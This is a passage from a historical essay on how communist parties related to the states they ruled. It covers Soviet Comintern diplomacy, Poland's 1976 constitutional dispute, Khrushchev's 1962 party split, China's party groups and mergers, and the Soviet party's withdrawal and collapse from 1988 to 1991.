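The party boasted at home that it directed the state, but Soviet diplomats relied abroad on the legal separation between the two, especially when foreign governments complained about the Communist International, or Comintern. The Bolsheviks had founded this worldwide organisation of Communist parties in Moscow in March 1919. Its members worked, sometimes illegally, to overthrow governments that the Soviet state wanted to trade with. *Zasady konspiracji partyjnej* (Kowalczyk, 2020) examines the "principles of party conspiracy" that a commission of the Comintern's executive drew up between 1923 and 1925.

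In a trade agreement of March 1921, the Soviet government promised Britain to refrain from hostile propaganda. That September, Lord Curzon, the British foreign secretary, complained that the Comintern was breaking the promise. Maxim Litvinov, the deputy commissar for foreign affairs, replied that the Comintern was merely based in Russia, and that some members of the Soviet government sat on its executive only as individuals. He added that a Belgian and a British minister had sat on the executive of the Second International, an older association of socialist parties, and nobody had held their governments responsible for it.

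Litvinov was formally right that Sovnarkom did not run the Comintern, but the comparison with the Belgian government and the Second International was misleading. The Belgian government had not funded the Second International or given it orders. The Soviet party supplied most of the Comintern's money, and Zinoviev, who chaired the Comintern's executive, was a full member of the Politburo. The Politburo had effective authority over the Comintern and Soviet foreign policy. Because the Politburo was not a state body, the government could disown its actions.

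Moscow kept to this position for two decades. In November 1933 Litvinov obtained American recognition partly by promising that his government would not allow groups on its territory that aimed to overthrow the political order of the United States. When the Comintern held a congress in Moscow in the summer of 1935, with American Communists taking part, Washington protested. Krestinsky, who had once kept the Politburo's special file and was by then a deputy foreign commissar, replied that the Soviet government could not take on obligations of any kind concerning the Comintern, and had not done so.

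These denials persuaded few diplomats, and Britain broke off relations in 1927, citing Soviet subversion. But the denials allowed a foreign government that wanted good relations to accept the formula without looking foolish, much as Roosevelt and Churchill later accepted United Nations seats for Ukraine and Byelorussia. Stalin dissolved the Comintern in 1943, when he needed the goodwill of his wartime allies, but support for foreign Communists continued in secret. Later papers in the Bukovsky Archive record Soviet money for the Italian party.

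### The Polish dispute of 1975–76

Poland's 1952 constitution did not mention the ruling party, the Polish United Workers' Party. In 1975, after the party had governed for more than two decades without such a clause, its leaders, under Edward Gierek, proposed writing its role into the constitution, along with several other changes. The episode is a fairly good test of what problems arise from codifying an arrangement that everyone already knows about.

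| Subject | Proposal of 1975 | Text of February 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| The party | Leading role in the state | Leading political force of society in building socialism |
| The Soviet Union | Unbreakable fraternal bond | Friendship and cooperation with the Soviet Union and other socialist states |
| Citizens' rights | Conditional on fulfilling duties to the country | A separate statement that citizens should fulfil their duties |

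In December 1975 the economist Edward Lipiński sent parliament a protest that became known as the Letter of 59, after the number of people who signed it, including the philosopher Leszek Kołakowski and the dissident Jacek Kuroń. They called for freedom of conscience, speech and work, and argued that an official leading role for one party was incompatible with these freedoms. They said the clause establishing that role would turn the party into an organ of state power that answered to nobody. Parliament could then no longer count as the highest authority, the government as the chief executive, or the courts as independent.

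The signatories knew that the amendment described existing practice. But as long as the constitution gave supreme power to parliament and left out the party, a critic could cite the text against the practice. The amendment would have removed that basis for criticism.

The Catholic bishops also protested, particularly against making rights depend on duties, and further letters in January 1976 condemned the Soviet clause as a threat to Polish sovereignty. The leadership softened all three passages. Parliament adopted the amendments on 10 February. Only the Catholic deputy Stanisław Stomma abstained, and he was not on the list of candidates at the election the following month.

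The change from "the state" to "society" did not affect who governed Poland, but it left parliament's legal supremacy formally intact, as the Letter of 59 had urged. The party had to retreat publicly to get its clause, and the campaign against it brought together people who continued to oppose the party. Lipiński and Kuroń helped found the Workers' Defence Committee that September, though strikes over food prices in June were the more immediate cause. It is uncertain how much of the anger was about the party's role, because the Soviet clause offended many Poles at least as much.

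A year later the Soviet leaders adopted a stronger version of what the Poles had resisted. Article 59 of their constitution made exercising rights inseparable from performing duties, and Article 6 gave the party the leading role in the state as well as in society. These articles met no comparable protest. The Soviet Union had no independent institution with the standing of the Polish Church, and the KGB had arrested Orlov and Ginzburg that February. The political risk of writing party rule into a constitution therefore seems to depend less on the wording than on whether anyone can organise against it.

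### What the rulers gained by admitting it

The public admission of the party's authority also helped officials decide whom to obey. A factory director might receive one instruction from his ministry and a different one from the provincial party secretary, who had no legal authority over him. He needed to know which to follow, and to have some confidence that his deputy, the local police and the prosecutor would agree. Because the party's authority was public doctrine, they all knew that the secretary's instruction took priority. If that authority had been secret, the secretary would have had to prove it to each of them.

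Stalin's secrecy law shows how badly a secret command can work. In 1947 he tightened the rules on disclosing state secrets. The new law imposed duties on thousands of officials, but ministers complained that many of them could not find out what their duties were because they were not cleared to read the decree. Harrison also quotes Andrei Zhdanov, the party chief in Leningrad, complaining in the 1930s that the people responsible for carrying out production programmes did not know what the programmes were. If the party had hidden its general authority as it hid these decrees, it would have had the same trouble everywhere.

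Hidden authority works better in a small circle. The Chinese leaders who agreed in 1987 to refer big questions to Deng Xiaoping did not publish the decision, and they hardly needed to, since few people had to act on it. The Soviet party had to be obeyed in every district. It could perhaps have informed its members privately, but it had about sixteen million of them in 1977, too many to keep a secret. This explains why party rule had to be common knowledge, but not why it had to be in the constitution. Poland's officials seem to have known whom to obey before 1976, when party rule was added to the Polish constitution.

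Ruling parties could also defend their power more easily in public than they could deny having it. Stalin could justify the ban on other parties by arguing that a society without hostile classes needed only one. The argument was weak, but teachers, newspapers and judges could repeat it. A ruling party that pretended to be one association among many would have had to explain why nobody could found another party.

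*Secrecy and State Capacity* (Harrison 2017) suggests that secrecy about decisions shielded rulers from lobbying beforehand and from judgement afterwards. It also let them test officials by watching how they handled the secrets entrusted to them. But secrecy created a lot of work. At least a third of the paperwork in the Lithuanian KGB's archive for 1954 to 1982 kept track of other secret papers. Harrison warns that other agencies may have spent less of their effort on this, which is plausible because one would expect a security police force to spend the most.

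The two policies supported each other. Officials obeyed the party because its supremacy was public, while ordinary people could seldom find out which of its leaders had made a bad decision, or whether a ministry had made it alone. But the party could not escape blame altogether, because it had declared itself the guiding force of the whole society and had nobody else to hold responsible when that society was doing badly. Article 6 also gave the party's opponents a short text to attack, and by 1989 they were openly demanding the article's repeal.

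## Party bodies taking over or merging with state bodies

The Soviet party officially condemned substitution, but communists disagreed seriously about whether it was wrong. Some leaders thought a party that ran farms and factories would stop being a party, while others thought running them was its most important work.

### Direction, substitution and merger

Under direction, the party settles what to do and a separate state body, with its own staff, does it, as in Sakharov's exile.

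Substitution means that a party body does a state body's work while the state body still exists, as when a provincial party secretary gave orders to the farms. In a merger, one staff serves both party and state, and the state body either exists only in name or no longer exists.

| Relation | Who decides | Who does the work | What remains of the state body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Party | State staff | A working organisation that takes orders |
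| Substitution | Party | Party staff | Employees and legal powers, but little to do |
| Merger | Party | A single staff for both | A name and the legal powers attached to it |

Party and state bodies can share leaders without merging. Politburo members ran several commissariats in the 1930s, but the commissariats still had their own employees, budgets and interests. The difference would show if the party stopped giving instructions. A ministry under party direction could carry on, perhaps in some confusion, but a merged one could not, because the people who did its work would have left with the party.

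### Why communists disagreed about the boundary

In *Partido y Estado en China*, Sperber (2023) describes two opposite dangers for a ruling party. If it stays out of administration, it may lose touch with the offices that have the staff, money and information, and its orders will have little effect. If it gets too involved, its members start to think like administrators, and the party dissolves into the bureaucracy it meant to control.

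The Bolsheviks had noticed both dangers by the early 1920s. At the congress of March 1921, Vladimir Maksimovsky attacked "departmentalism", party members' habit of defending whichever agency the party had sent them to run. Alexandra Kollontai, who spoke for the Workers' Opposition faction, feared that work in state offices would dilute the party's working-class outlook. A year later Lenin compared the state to a car that was not going where the driver wanted. The obvious remedies conflicted, because sending more party members into the ministries would give the party more control over them but would also expose more members to the ministries' point of view.

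Marxist doctrine held that the state would wither away under communism, but it did not settle who would do the state's work in the meantime. One could argue that the party should take over the ministries' functions as the ministries disappeared, or that communism was a long way off and building it required strong ministries. Either answer would shift work and power from some officials to others, so the debate was always partly about their interests.

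### Khrushchev, Suslov and the split of 1962

Both positions had powerful supporters in the decade after Stalin's death. *The New Soviet Constitution and the Party-State Issue in CPSU Politics, 1956-1966* (Parkinson, 1966), a declassified CIA study, follows the argument through the attempts to write a new constitution.

In November 1957, a few months after he broke up the industrial ministries, Khrushchev revived the idea that the state would wither away. Stalin had shelved it, arguing that a socialist country needed a strong state as long as capitalist enemies surrounded it. At the party congress of January 1959, Khrushchev proposed moving state functions to "social organisations". Trade unions and local soviets would take over health services and resorts, and volunteer patrols and "comrades' courts" would do some of the work of the police and judges. But he also called the party the highest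 form of social organisation, so although the plan seemed to shrink the state, it would have given much of the state's work to the party.

Khrushchev wanted party officials to care about output. At a Central Committee meeting in June 1959, someone asked him in a note why everyone was talking about industry instead of party work. He replied that if a factory made a faulty component while its party organiser lectured on building communism, the organiser would be more useful improving the factory's work.

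P. S. Romashkin, who directed the Academy of Sciences' law institute, took the idea furthest. At a conference in February 1961, he predicted that the soviets, the party and the trade unions would grow together into a "multipurpose organisation" with many features of the party. He expected this merger to be completed in the distant future. Once everyone had a communist outlook, he predicted, the party itself would gradually dissolve into the people.

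The main opponent was Mikhail Suslov, the party's senior ideologist. Two days after Khrushchev's speech in January 1959, he told the same congress that the growth of social organisations "by no means leads to a reduction of the role of the state". In his view, the party's job was to guide and educate. Parkinson thinks Suslov defended the ministries largely for the party's sake, because a party that ran the economy would lose its separate identity. Kosygin defended them on the more practical ground that a complicated economy needed technical experts.

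Suslov's supporters cited the 1919 party congress's resolution that the party should guide the soviets and not replace them. Khrushchev's supporters instead cited a passage from the same congress about the state eventually dissolving, and they avoided the resolution's restriction by classing the soviets as social organisations. When Khrushchev repeated the warning against replacement in February 1959, he applied it only to the soviets and did not mention the state's other organs.

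Khrushchev lost the argument over the party programme of October 1961, which used Suslov's formula on the state and printed it in bold type. But a year later he got much of what he wanted in practice. In September 1962 *Pravda* announced a newly deciphered text by Lenin, which Khrushchev's supporters used to argue that economic work came before political work. At a meeting from 19 to 23 November, the Central Committee agreed to reorganise the party by type of production. It split the lower party committees, and the soviets beside them, into one set for industry and another for agriculture, so a province could now have two first secretaries. The meeting also set up a joint Party-State Control Committee under Aleksandr Shelepin, a former head of the KGB, to supervise state agencies.

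This was a long step towards substitution. A party committee that existed to look after farming could hardly confine itself to political guidance.

The arrangement lasted two years. The Central Committee removed Khrushchev in October 1964 and reunited the party committees in November. *Pravda* explained that the split had "pushed party committees into replacing economic organs". Two lawyers soon reminded readers of *Izvestia* of the full 1919 wording, including the part about state organs that Khrushchev had left out. By the autumn of 1965 the industrial ministries were back too. The state had already stopped shrinking before Khrushchev fell. According to official figures cited by Parkinson, its administrative staff fell by a quarter between 1953 and 1957, but grew by about 46,000 in his last year and by another 86,000 in 1965.

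Parkinson had no access to the leaders' discussions and inferred their positions largely from speeches, party newspapers and law journals. He relies heavily on omissions. For example, he counts it against Khrushchev's constitutional plans that Suslov did not mention them in 1959. But a speaker may leave something out for many reasons, and a lawyer who disagreed with Romashkin may have been speaking for himself. The study is therefore better evidence for what the two sides said than for who backed each article.

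The quick reversal shows that the 1962 scheme was unpopular with the people who voted on it. Suslov gave the main report against Khrushchev at the meeting that removed him, which fits the study's account. But provincial first secretaries made up a large part of the Central Committee, and the split had taken away roughly half of each man's domain, so they had enough reason to undo it even if they held no view on the nature of the party. Ending the split did not stop substitution, because the secretaries still had to answer for harvests and factory output.

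### Party groups and commissions in China

China copied the Soviet arrangement in the 1950s, but its party now reaches further into state bodies than the Soviet party did. It does this mainly through party groups (*dangzu*), such as the core group that approved appointments at the People's Bank. Ministries, courts and state companies have them too. A group has three to nine members and answers to the party committee that appointed it. In a provincial government, the group typically includes the governor, the deputy governors who belong to the party, and the head of the governor's office. Sperber reports more than 125,000 of these groups, up from about 80,000 in 2015.

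The party's rules authorise a party group to "discuss and decide" the important questions in its institution, so the group has more authority than the minister. Usually the minister is also the group's secretary, so this makes no visible difference. It did in 2007, when Chen Zhu, a scientist who belonged to no party, became health minister. His predecessor, Gao Qiang, stayed on as a deputy minister and as secretary of the party group. Gao was formally Chen's subordinate, but he chaired the body that made the ministry's main decisions.

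Soviet party branches had a weaker position inside ministries than the Chinese groups do. They could investigate and report mismanagement, but they did not run the ministry. The Chinese groups still direct the ministry rather than merge with it, since the ministry's own staff do the work and the ministry issues the orders. But at the top of a ministry, the group and the ministry are so close that this direction is almost a merger.

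The party also has central commissions, where top leaders set policy for several ministries at once. Since becoming general secretary in 2012, Xi Jinping has added commissions for national security, the internet, finance, and science and technology. In 2023 the party made the Ministry of Science and Technology the working office of the science commission, so the ministry prepares the papers for the party body that directs it.

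The armed forces are the oldest case of merger. The People's Liberation Army grew out of a force the party founded in 1927, and the party has commanded it since. The 1975 constitution gave command to the party's chairman, and the state had no military commission. The 1982 constitution created one, the Central Military Commission of the People's Republic, which has the same members and staff as the party's commission. Chinese officials call this "one institution with two names". Sperber describes the state commission and the defence ministry as nameplates for the party commission, useful for dealing with foreign armed forces.

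The institution can briefly have a different chairman under each of its two names. In September 2004 Jiang Zemin handed the chairmanship of the party commission to Hu Jintao but remained chairman of the state commission until the following March, because the legal appointment had to wait for the annual session of the National People's Congress.

### The plan to separate party and state, and its reversal

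In August 1980 Deng Xiaoping told the Politburo that party committees should stop issuing instructions on matters within the government's competence. The State Council (China's central government) and local governments would discuss and decide them instead. During the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76, "revolutionary committees" had replaced both party and government bodies in many places, and Deng wanted clear boundaries between the two again. He expected the party to lead more effectively if it kept to setting general policy and checking that officials carried it out.

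Little changed until the party congress of 1987, when Zhao Ziyang called for a "separation of party and government", meaning a separation of their functions. Over the next few months, the party dissolved its groups in most government bodies and cut back the departments that duplicated ministries. It also gave the State Council control over some appointments.

The reversal began after Zhao's fall in June 1989. The party restored the groups, and its 1992 congress put the old provisions back into the party's rules. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed. Chen Xi, who headed the party's Organization Department, wrote in 2019 that an important cause of the collapse was that the Soviet party had abandoned its leadership in practice. Leaders who believe this have a strong reason not to try Zhao's plan again, whether or not it is true. In March 2017 Wang Qishan, who ran the party's anti-corruption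 campaign, said that under the party's leadership there was only a division of labour between party and government, not a separation.

A constitutional amendment followed in March 2018. Article 1 now calls the party's leadership the "defining feature" of socialism with Chinese characteristics. Party rule had also appeared in the articles of the 1975 constitution, which described the National People's Congress as the highest organ of state power "under the leadership of the Communist Party". The 1982 constitution mentioned the party only in its preamble until the 2018 amendment. The party governed throughout, so these changes in wording are a poor guide to how much power it had.

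In March 2024 the congress revised the law on the State Council for the first time since 1982. The new text requires the government to uphold the party's leadership and carry out the decisions of the party's Central Committee. Ministers had long done both as a matter of political discipline, but the law made them a legal duty. It also leaves a future premier less room to argue that the government answers only to the congress.

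### How the Propaganda Department absorbed the press and film offices

Until 2018, a government agency called the State Administration of Press, Publication, Radio, Film and Television supervised China's publishers and approved its films and video games. The Central Committee's Propaganda Department directed the agency in the ordinary way, by telling it what to encourage and what to suppress.

In March 2018 the party moved the agency's press, publishing and film offices into its Propaganda Department. This put censors who had worked for a government that followed the party's guidance directly under the party. Broadcasting stayed with the government, under a smaller agency. The transferred offices kept state names, the National Press and Publication Administration and the China Film Administration, which the department uses when it acts in a legal capacity. A deputy head of the department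 took charge of the film administration.

The move disrupted the regulators' work, and they approved no new video games from the end of March until December 2018. The reorganisation was probably not the only cause, since the leadership was also worried about addiction and children's eyesight. In August 2021 the National Press and Publication Administration allowed players under eighteen to play online games only from eight to nine in the evening on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Game companies had to obey this as a state agency's rule, although the agency was a set of offices in a party department.

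By keeping the state names, the party avoided having to rewrite Chinese laws. These laws give powers over films and publications to government authorities, and the law on suing the administration covers state agencies rather than party departments. Foreign companies also expect to deal with a government. The Soviet Politburo had a similar reason in 1976 for wanting a Presidium decree before it put Bukovsky on a plane.

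Merger also has disadvantages for the party. A department that issues the licences itself has no separate agency to blame for unpopular decisions. It also checks its own work, and processing many routine applications leaves it less time to set policy. Kuznetsov had a related worry in 1946, when he tried to get the Soviet party's staff out of coal and steel.

### The rules of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 China's leadership made a mild version of the Soviet complaint about substitution, two years after Sperber wrote that nobody in Chinese politics could still raise one like it. Xinhua's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations on decision-making, deliberation* (2025) reported that the Politburo met on 30 June to discuss rules for the central commissions. The commissions were to plan, discuss and oversee major tasks, but they "must avoid taking over others' functions or overstepping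 boundaries".

The word "others" could equally mean ministries or other party bodies. The same meeting praised the commissions for strengthening the party's central leadership, so it was clearly not reviving Zhao's plan. Some people speculated that the rules might be a check on Xi. Bishop (2025), in *June Politburo meeting and study session*, an issue of his newsletter on Chinese politics, doubted this and thought the rules were more likely to help Xi get his decisions carried out. The official report is too short to settle the question. But if Xi chairs the main commissions himself, rules that make them work better will probably increase his control.

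In December 2025 the Central Committee revised the rules for the party's departments and other working bodies. According to Xinhua's *CPC issues revised regulations on its working bodies* (2025), the revised rules "consolidate the achievements" of the reform of party and state institutions. This suggests the party means to keep mergers like the one in the Propaganda Department.

Rules for local party committees followed in November 2026, and Xinhua published the text in *中共中央印发《中国共产党地方委员会工作条例》* (2026). Under them, a committee decides the major questions in its area, then uses "legal procedures" to turn the party's positions into local laws, government rules or other orders. It recommends important officials to state bodies. Its members generally include the area's government leaders and the heads of the local people's congress, court and prosecutor's office. The committee must also support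 these institutions in working "independently" and in coordination, according to the law.

These clauses describe the party directing separate state bodies. The party needs those bodies because its positions can pass through legal procedures only if another institution has the power to make law. China is therefore keeping separate party and state hierarchies in every province, city and county, even as it merges certain central agencies. The Soviet party used much the same procedure but marked the papers top secret, whereas the Chinese party publishes its procedure through the state news agency.

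### Party leaders who are also heads of state

Party and state can also merge when one person leads both. In 1977 Brezhnev became the first Soviet party leader to also serve as head of state. Nicolae Ceaușescu had already combined the posts in Romania in 1967, Gustáv Husák in Czechoslovakia in 1975 and Erich Honecker in East Germany in 1976. Brezhnev also chaired the Defence Council, and Sperber sees his three offices as the model for China, where Jiang Zemin became president in 1993 while leading the party and its military commission. Hu Jintao and Xi Jinping later held the same three posts. Sperber calls Jiang the first to hold all three, but Mao Zedong held their equivalents from 1954 to 1959.

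By late 2026 all five remaining communist states had placed both positions in the same hands:

| Country | Leader | Led the party from | Head of state from |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Xi Jinping | November 2012 | March 2013 |
| Vietnam | Tô Lâm | August 2024 | April 2026 (also May–October 2024) |
| Laos | Thongloun Sisoulith | January 2021 | March 2021 |
| Cuba | Miguel Díaz-Canel | April 2021 | April 2018 |
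| North Korea | Kim Jong Un | April 2012 | 2019, as head of the State Affairs Commission |

Giving one person the top party and state posts makes a country's power structure easier for outsiders to understand. When Brezhnev signed an arms treaty with Jimmy Carter in 1979, he was the head of the Soviet state as well as a party official. But party-state dualism continues under a shared leader, because the party and the state are still two organisations. Under Xi, China still has a premier, as well as ministries and a legislature with party groups inside them.

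Cases where the posts of party leader and head of state separated again are better evidence of which one carries the power. Gorbachev let Gromyko become head of state in July 1985 and still ran the country. In Vietnam, Nguyễn Phú Trọng held both posts from 2018 to 2021, then gave up the presidency and remained the country's most powerful politician. The next two presidents, Nguyễn Xuân Phúc and Võ Văn Thưởng, resigned under pressure from the party in January 2023 and March 2024. In each case the party's Central Committee agreed to the resignation before the National Assembly voted on it. Tô Lâm gave up the presidency in October 2024, two months after he became party leader, with no obvious loss of power.

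In 2018 the National People's Congress removed China's presidential term limits, another case of changing a state office to fit party ones. The constitution had limited presidents to two terms, but the general secretary and the chairman of the military commission had no such limit. Official commentators defended the change by arguing that the three posts should match.

Even a leader who holds both the top party post and the top state post may not have the final word. When Díaz-Canel took over the Cuban party from Raúl Castro in April 2021, he told the party congress that he would consult Castro on the most important strategic decisions. Chinese leaders made a similar arrangement with Deng in 1987 but kept it secret. Díaz-Canel could consult Castro without obeying him, so Castro may have had only influence, but the promise shows that holding Cuba's highest formal offices did not settle who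 would win a disagreement.

Combining the posts mainly removes the appearance of dualism at the top. It could do more if the state presidency had a strong staff and a source of authority outside the party, such as a contested election, because the president could then give orders without going through the party. China's presidency is largely ceremonial and has neither. Gorbachev, who took a new and stronger presidency in March 1990, was the one Soviet leader who tried to move his power from the party to the state.

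## What happened when the party withdrew, 1988 to 1992

Between 1988 and 1991 Gorbachev removed most of the party's direction of the soviets. The results are the closest thing there is to a test of how much the state organs could do without the party. The test is imperfect because the economy was failing at the same time and the party never gave up control completely.

There are two main explanations of what happened after the party withdrew. On the dormant-powers view, the state organs had real legal powers all along, which took effect once the party stopped directing them. On the elections view, competitive elections and popular movements gave the organs their power, and the legal text mattered little.

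### The party cuts its own staff

At the Nineteenth Party Conference, held in Moscow from 28 June to 1 July 1988, Gorbachev proposed that the Central Committee's departments stop matching the branches of government, so that party officials would no longer do the ministries' work. *The Disintegration of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union* (Ogushi, 2005) uses the party's archives to trace what happened next.

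That August the Central Committee's apparatus had 1,940 officials and 1,275 support staff. In September the Politburo approved Gorbachev's plan, and twenty departments became nine. A single Social-Economic Department, with a planned staff of 157, replaced eight of the old ones. Accounts of how many officials left are inconsistent, even within one January 1990 issue of the party's journal, where one article gave 536 and another gave 600.

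These numbers understate how much of its work the Secretariat lost. The departments brought it 274 major questions in 1987 but only 54 in 1989. Six new commissions of Central Committee members were supposed to supervise the departments but met only four to six times in a year and a half. Ligachev blamed the reorganisation for depriving the party of a working staff, while Gorbachev accused party officials of sabotage.

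The soviets mostly did not begin to govern when the party stepped back, even though they had the legal powers to do so. An official of the party's personnel department reported in 1989 that district soviets had no sections for the branches of the economy that the party had just stopped managing. Questions about those branches came back to the party, where his department had to deal with them because the specialists had gone.

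At the party congress of July 1990, Aleksandr Vlasov, who had headed the Russian republic's government, said that the soviets had been unprepared "at all levels" for the work the party had handed over. Anatoly Lukyanov, the chairman of the Supreme Soviet, spoke of a "power vacuum". Both men had made their careers in the party and had some reason to exaggerate how much the country needed it. Anatoly Sobchak, the reformist chairman of Leningrad's city soviet, told the congress that the party was still interfering. The party could have left a vacuum and still been interfering, because local secretaries could keep giving orders after the central departments had stopped.

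Ogushi points to a flaw in the legal structure that party control had hidden. Under the 1977 constitution, a local executive committee answered both to the soviet that had elected it and to the executive body above it. The party had settled disagreements between the two. Without the party, the committee had no rule for deciding which of its two lawful superiors to obey.

He also argues that the vacuum shows how much the state had depended on the party, which counts against the view that the ministries had already captured the party.

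### Elections with more than one candidate

On 1 December 1988 the old Supreme Soviet, whose deputies had all won single-candidate elections, approved a new electoral system and its own abolition at the party's request. A Congress of People's Deputies would meet once a year and elect a smaller Supreme Soviet to sit for most of the year. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The New Soviet Elite* (1989) described the design just before the vote. Of the 2,250 seats, 1,500 were for territorial districts and 750 were for official organisations. The party had 100 of these reserved seats and nominated exactly 100 candidates for them.

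About 87 per cent of the deputies who won seats that spring belonged to the party, so by membership little had changed, but voters defeated more than thirty regional party secretaries. In Leningrad the first secretary, Yuri Solovyov, ran unopposed and still lost, because most voters crossed out his name. Soviet law had long required a candidate to win more than half the votes, so voters could in principle have done this for decades, but anyone who went into the booth to cross out a name had drawn attention to himself.

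That summer the new Supreme Soviet questioned Premier Nikolai Ryzhkov's nominees for minister and rejected several, including a deputy premier, Vladimir Kamentsev. Its predecessor had held the same legal power over appointments since the 1930s and had approved the party's choices. The party had chosen these nominees too, so the rejections were an open defeat over appointments, the matter it had guarded most closely.

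The republics held their own elections in 1990. In May the new Russian parliament elected Boris Yeltsin as its chairman by 535 votes to 467. Gorbachev had dismissed Yeltsin as Moscow party leader in 1987 and wanted someone else as chairman. The losing candidate was Vlasov, who told the party congress about the unprepared soviets just over five weeks later.

### The end of the monopoly and the new presidency

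In December 1989 the Congress voted 1,138 to 839 against discussing Article 6, which made the party the leading force in the state. By then Lithuania's parliament had already struck the equivalent clause from the republic's constitution. On 4 February 1990 a huge crowd marched through Moscow to demand repeal, and within days the Central Committee agreed to give up the party's monopoly on power. In March the Congress amended the article by 1,771 votes to 164, with 74 abstentions. The new version still named the party, but only alongside other parties and movements that could help make policy through their elected deputies.

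Even this vote followed the old procedure, since the Central Committee had decided the question before the Congress approved it. The Congress would probably not have amended the article that month if the committee had refused. But the committee itself yielded to outside pressure, which it had not had to do in 1977.

At the same session the Congress created the office of president and elected Gorbachev to it by 1,329 votes to 495. He was the only candidate, and he chose not to stand in a popular election. He now had a legal basis for ruling without the party, but he had hardly anyone to carry out his orders. According to Ogushi, the presidency had no staff of its own until December 1990 and still had fewer than 400 people by August 1991, while the government had about 1,600. When party officials lost their jobs in 1989 and 1990, many of those whose transfers appear in the archives went to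 work for the Supreme Soviet instead.

The party continued to withdraw on paper. After July 1990 Gorbachev was the only member of the Politburo with a state post. In August the Secretariat decided to confirm only party appointments, which would cut its list from about 15,000 posts to 2,000. The final list, dated 6 August 1991, still included the vice-president and the prime minister, but only so that the party could keep information about them. But the party kept its right to confirm the secretaries of party committees in the army and the KGB.

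Some state business still went through the party. The Moscow Times' *Party Kept Governing, Court Told* reports Ryzhkov's 1992 testimony about a May 1990 document in which Gorbachev, acting as head of the Politburo, let the government sell gold and diamonds. Ryzhkov suggested that Gorbachev might have confused his two roles. Because Gorbachev held both posts, his staff may not have cared much which letterhead they used. But the approval came two months after the party had given up its constitutional role.

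### The republics use their constitutions

No union republic had ever tried to use its legal right to secede, but some local assemblies began to act on their formal powers even before the party made its cuts. On 20 February 1988, after mass demonstrations, the soviet of Nagorno-Karabakh, a mostly Armenian region of Azerbaijan, asked for the region's transfer to Armenia. That November, Estonia's Supreme Soviet declared the republic sovereign and claimed the right to veto union laws.

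The deputies in both places had won uncontested elections. In Estonia, a large popular movement backed them, and the new party leader, Vaino Väljas, supported the declaration.

| Body | Contested election? | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagorno-Karabakh's soviet, February 1988 | No | Asked to join Armenia | Moscow refused |
| Estonia's Supreme Soviet, November 1988 | No | Claimed a veto over union laws | Moscow declared the veto invalid |
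| Lithuania's Supreme Soviet, March 1990 | Yes | Declared independence | Moscow imposed a blockade but did not regain control |
| Russia's Congress, June 1990 | Yes | Put Russian law above union law | Officials received conflicting orders |
| Turkmenistan's Supreme Soviet, August 1990 | Hardly | Declared sovereignty | The party leader became president |

By the end of 1990 all fifteen republics had declared sovereignty or independence. In April of that year the Supreme Soviet responded to the Lithuanians with a law that required a two-thirds majority in a referendum and a transition of up to five years before a republic could leave. The law made leaving very hard, but by passing it Moscow conceded that the old clause giving republics the right to secede had some force.

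### The coup and Yeltsin's decrees

In June 1991 Russian voters elected Yeltsin president of their republic with 57 per cent of the vote. On 20 July he banned party organisations from state bodies in Russia. Those organisations were already falling apart. Between January and May, 305 members in the republic's ministries and agencies had left the party and 33 had joined. The party's newspapers called the decree illegal, but no large protests followed.

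On 19 August 1991 a group of senior officials announced that Gorbachev was too ill to govern and that a State Committee for the State of Emergency had taken over. They included the vice-president, the prime minister, the defence and interior ministers, and the head of the KGB. Elke Fein notes in Fischer, Pleines and Schröder (2012), *Movements, Migrants, Marginalisation*, that the plotters appealed to the Soviet constitution to justify themselves. The men who removed Khrushchev in 1964 had gone to the party's Central Committee, but the 1991 plotters, who wanted to preserve the old order, acted through state offices and cited the vice-president's legal right to stand in for the president.

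The coup collapsed in three days. Large crowds defended the Russian parliament, Yeltsin declared the plotters' committee unlawful, and the army units in Moscow would not attack. The party's Central Committee and many local committees had supported the plotters, according to the Presidential Library's *The activity of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union*. Yeltsin suspended the Russian branch of the party on 23 August and took control of party property two days later. On 6 November he banned the Soviet party and its Russian branch from operating in Russia and ordered their organisations dissolved.

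State organs elsewhere did the same. On 29 August the Soviet parliament suspended the party throughout the country. In Ukraine the Presidium of the republic's parliament suspended the Communist Party and then banned it. The Constitutional Court of Ukraine (2001) later held that the Presidium had exceeded its powers. For decades, presidiums had signed what the party sent them, whether or not it was lawful, and this one was just as careless about the law when it acted against the party.

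The Soviet Union lasted until December 1991, when the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus dissolved it in an agreement that cited their republics' status as founders under the 1922 union treaty.

### Dormant powers or elections?

The local soviets are the best evidence against the dormant-powers view in its simple form. They had wide legal powers, but many still could not govern after the party stopped using its own departments to manage their work. Contested elections in 1990 did not solve the problem, since Vlasov and Lukyanov were describing the vacuum several months later. The soviets lacked trained staff and a clear chain of command, which neither a constitution nor an election provides by itself.

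Nagorno-Karabakh and Estonia also fit the elections view better, at least if that view gives popular movements most of the credit. Their assemblies acted when crowds gathered outside, although the party was still in charge, the law had not changed, and the deputies were the same ones who had been voting unanimously for years.

The contest between Gorbachev and Yeltsin supports the same conclusion. Gorbachev's presidency legally outranked Yeltsin's, but after the coup, officials in Moscow increasingly obeyed Yeltsin, who had won a popular election. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because Gorbachev had appointed most of the men who betrayed him, and that alone would have damaged him badly.

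The elections view explains Turkmenistan less well. The republic had no strong popular movement, and its party leader, Saparmurat Niyazov, ran for president unopposed in October 1990, officially winning 98 per cent of the vote. He and other Central Asian party leaders moved their power into state offices because those offices were becoming more useful than the party's. They might not have tried this if movements elsewhere had not already weakened Moscow. But voters did not force them to do it, and state titles that had been largely ceremonial served them well.

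The new borders are the strongest evidence that the legal text mattered, because popular support alone would probably have produced different ones. The fifteen union republics became fifteen internationally recognised states. Tatarstan had about twice as many people as Estonia, and Chechnya had a determined independence movement, but both were autonomous units inside Russia, and the Soviet constitution gave such units no right to secede. Foreign governments treated them as part of Russia.

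So the elections view better explains why people began to use the state organs against the party, and the law explains much about which organs were worth using. Once the party could no longer tell officials, soldiers and foreign diplomats whom to deal with, they needed another answer that everyone would recognise. The constitution already provided one, though few people had taken it seriously before.

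### The judgment of 30 November 1992

Thirty-seven pro-Communist legislators challenged Yeltsin's decrees in Russia's new Constitutional Court, according to Deseret News. Other deputies then asked the court to declare the party unconstitutional, and the court heard both petitions together. The trial opened on 7 July 1992 and took fifty-two sessions, with forty-six witnesses.

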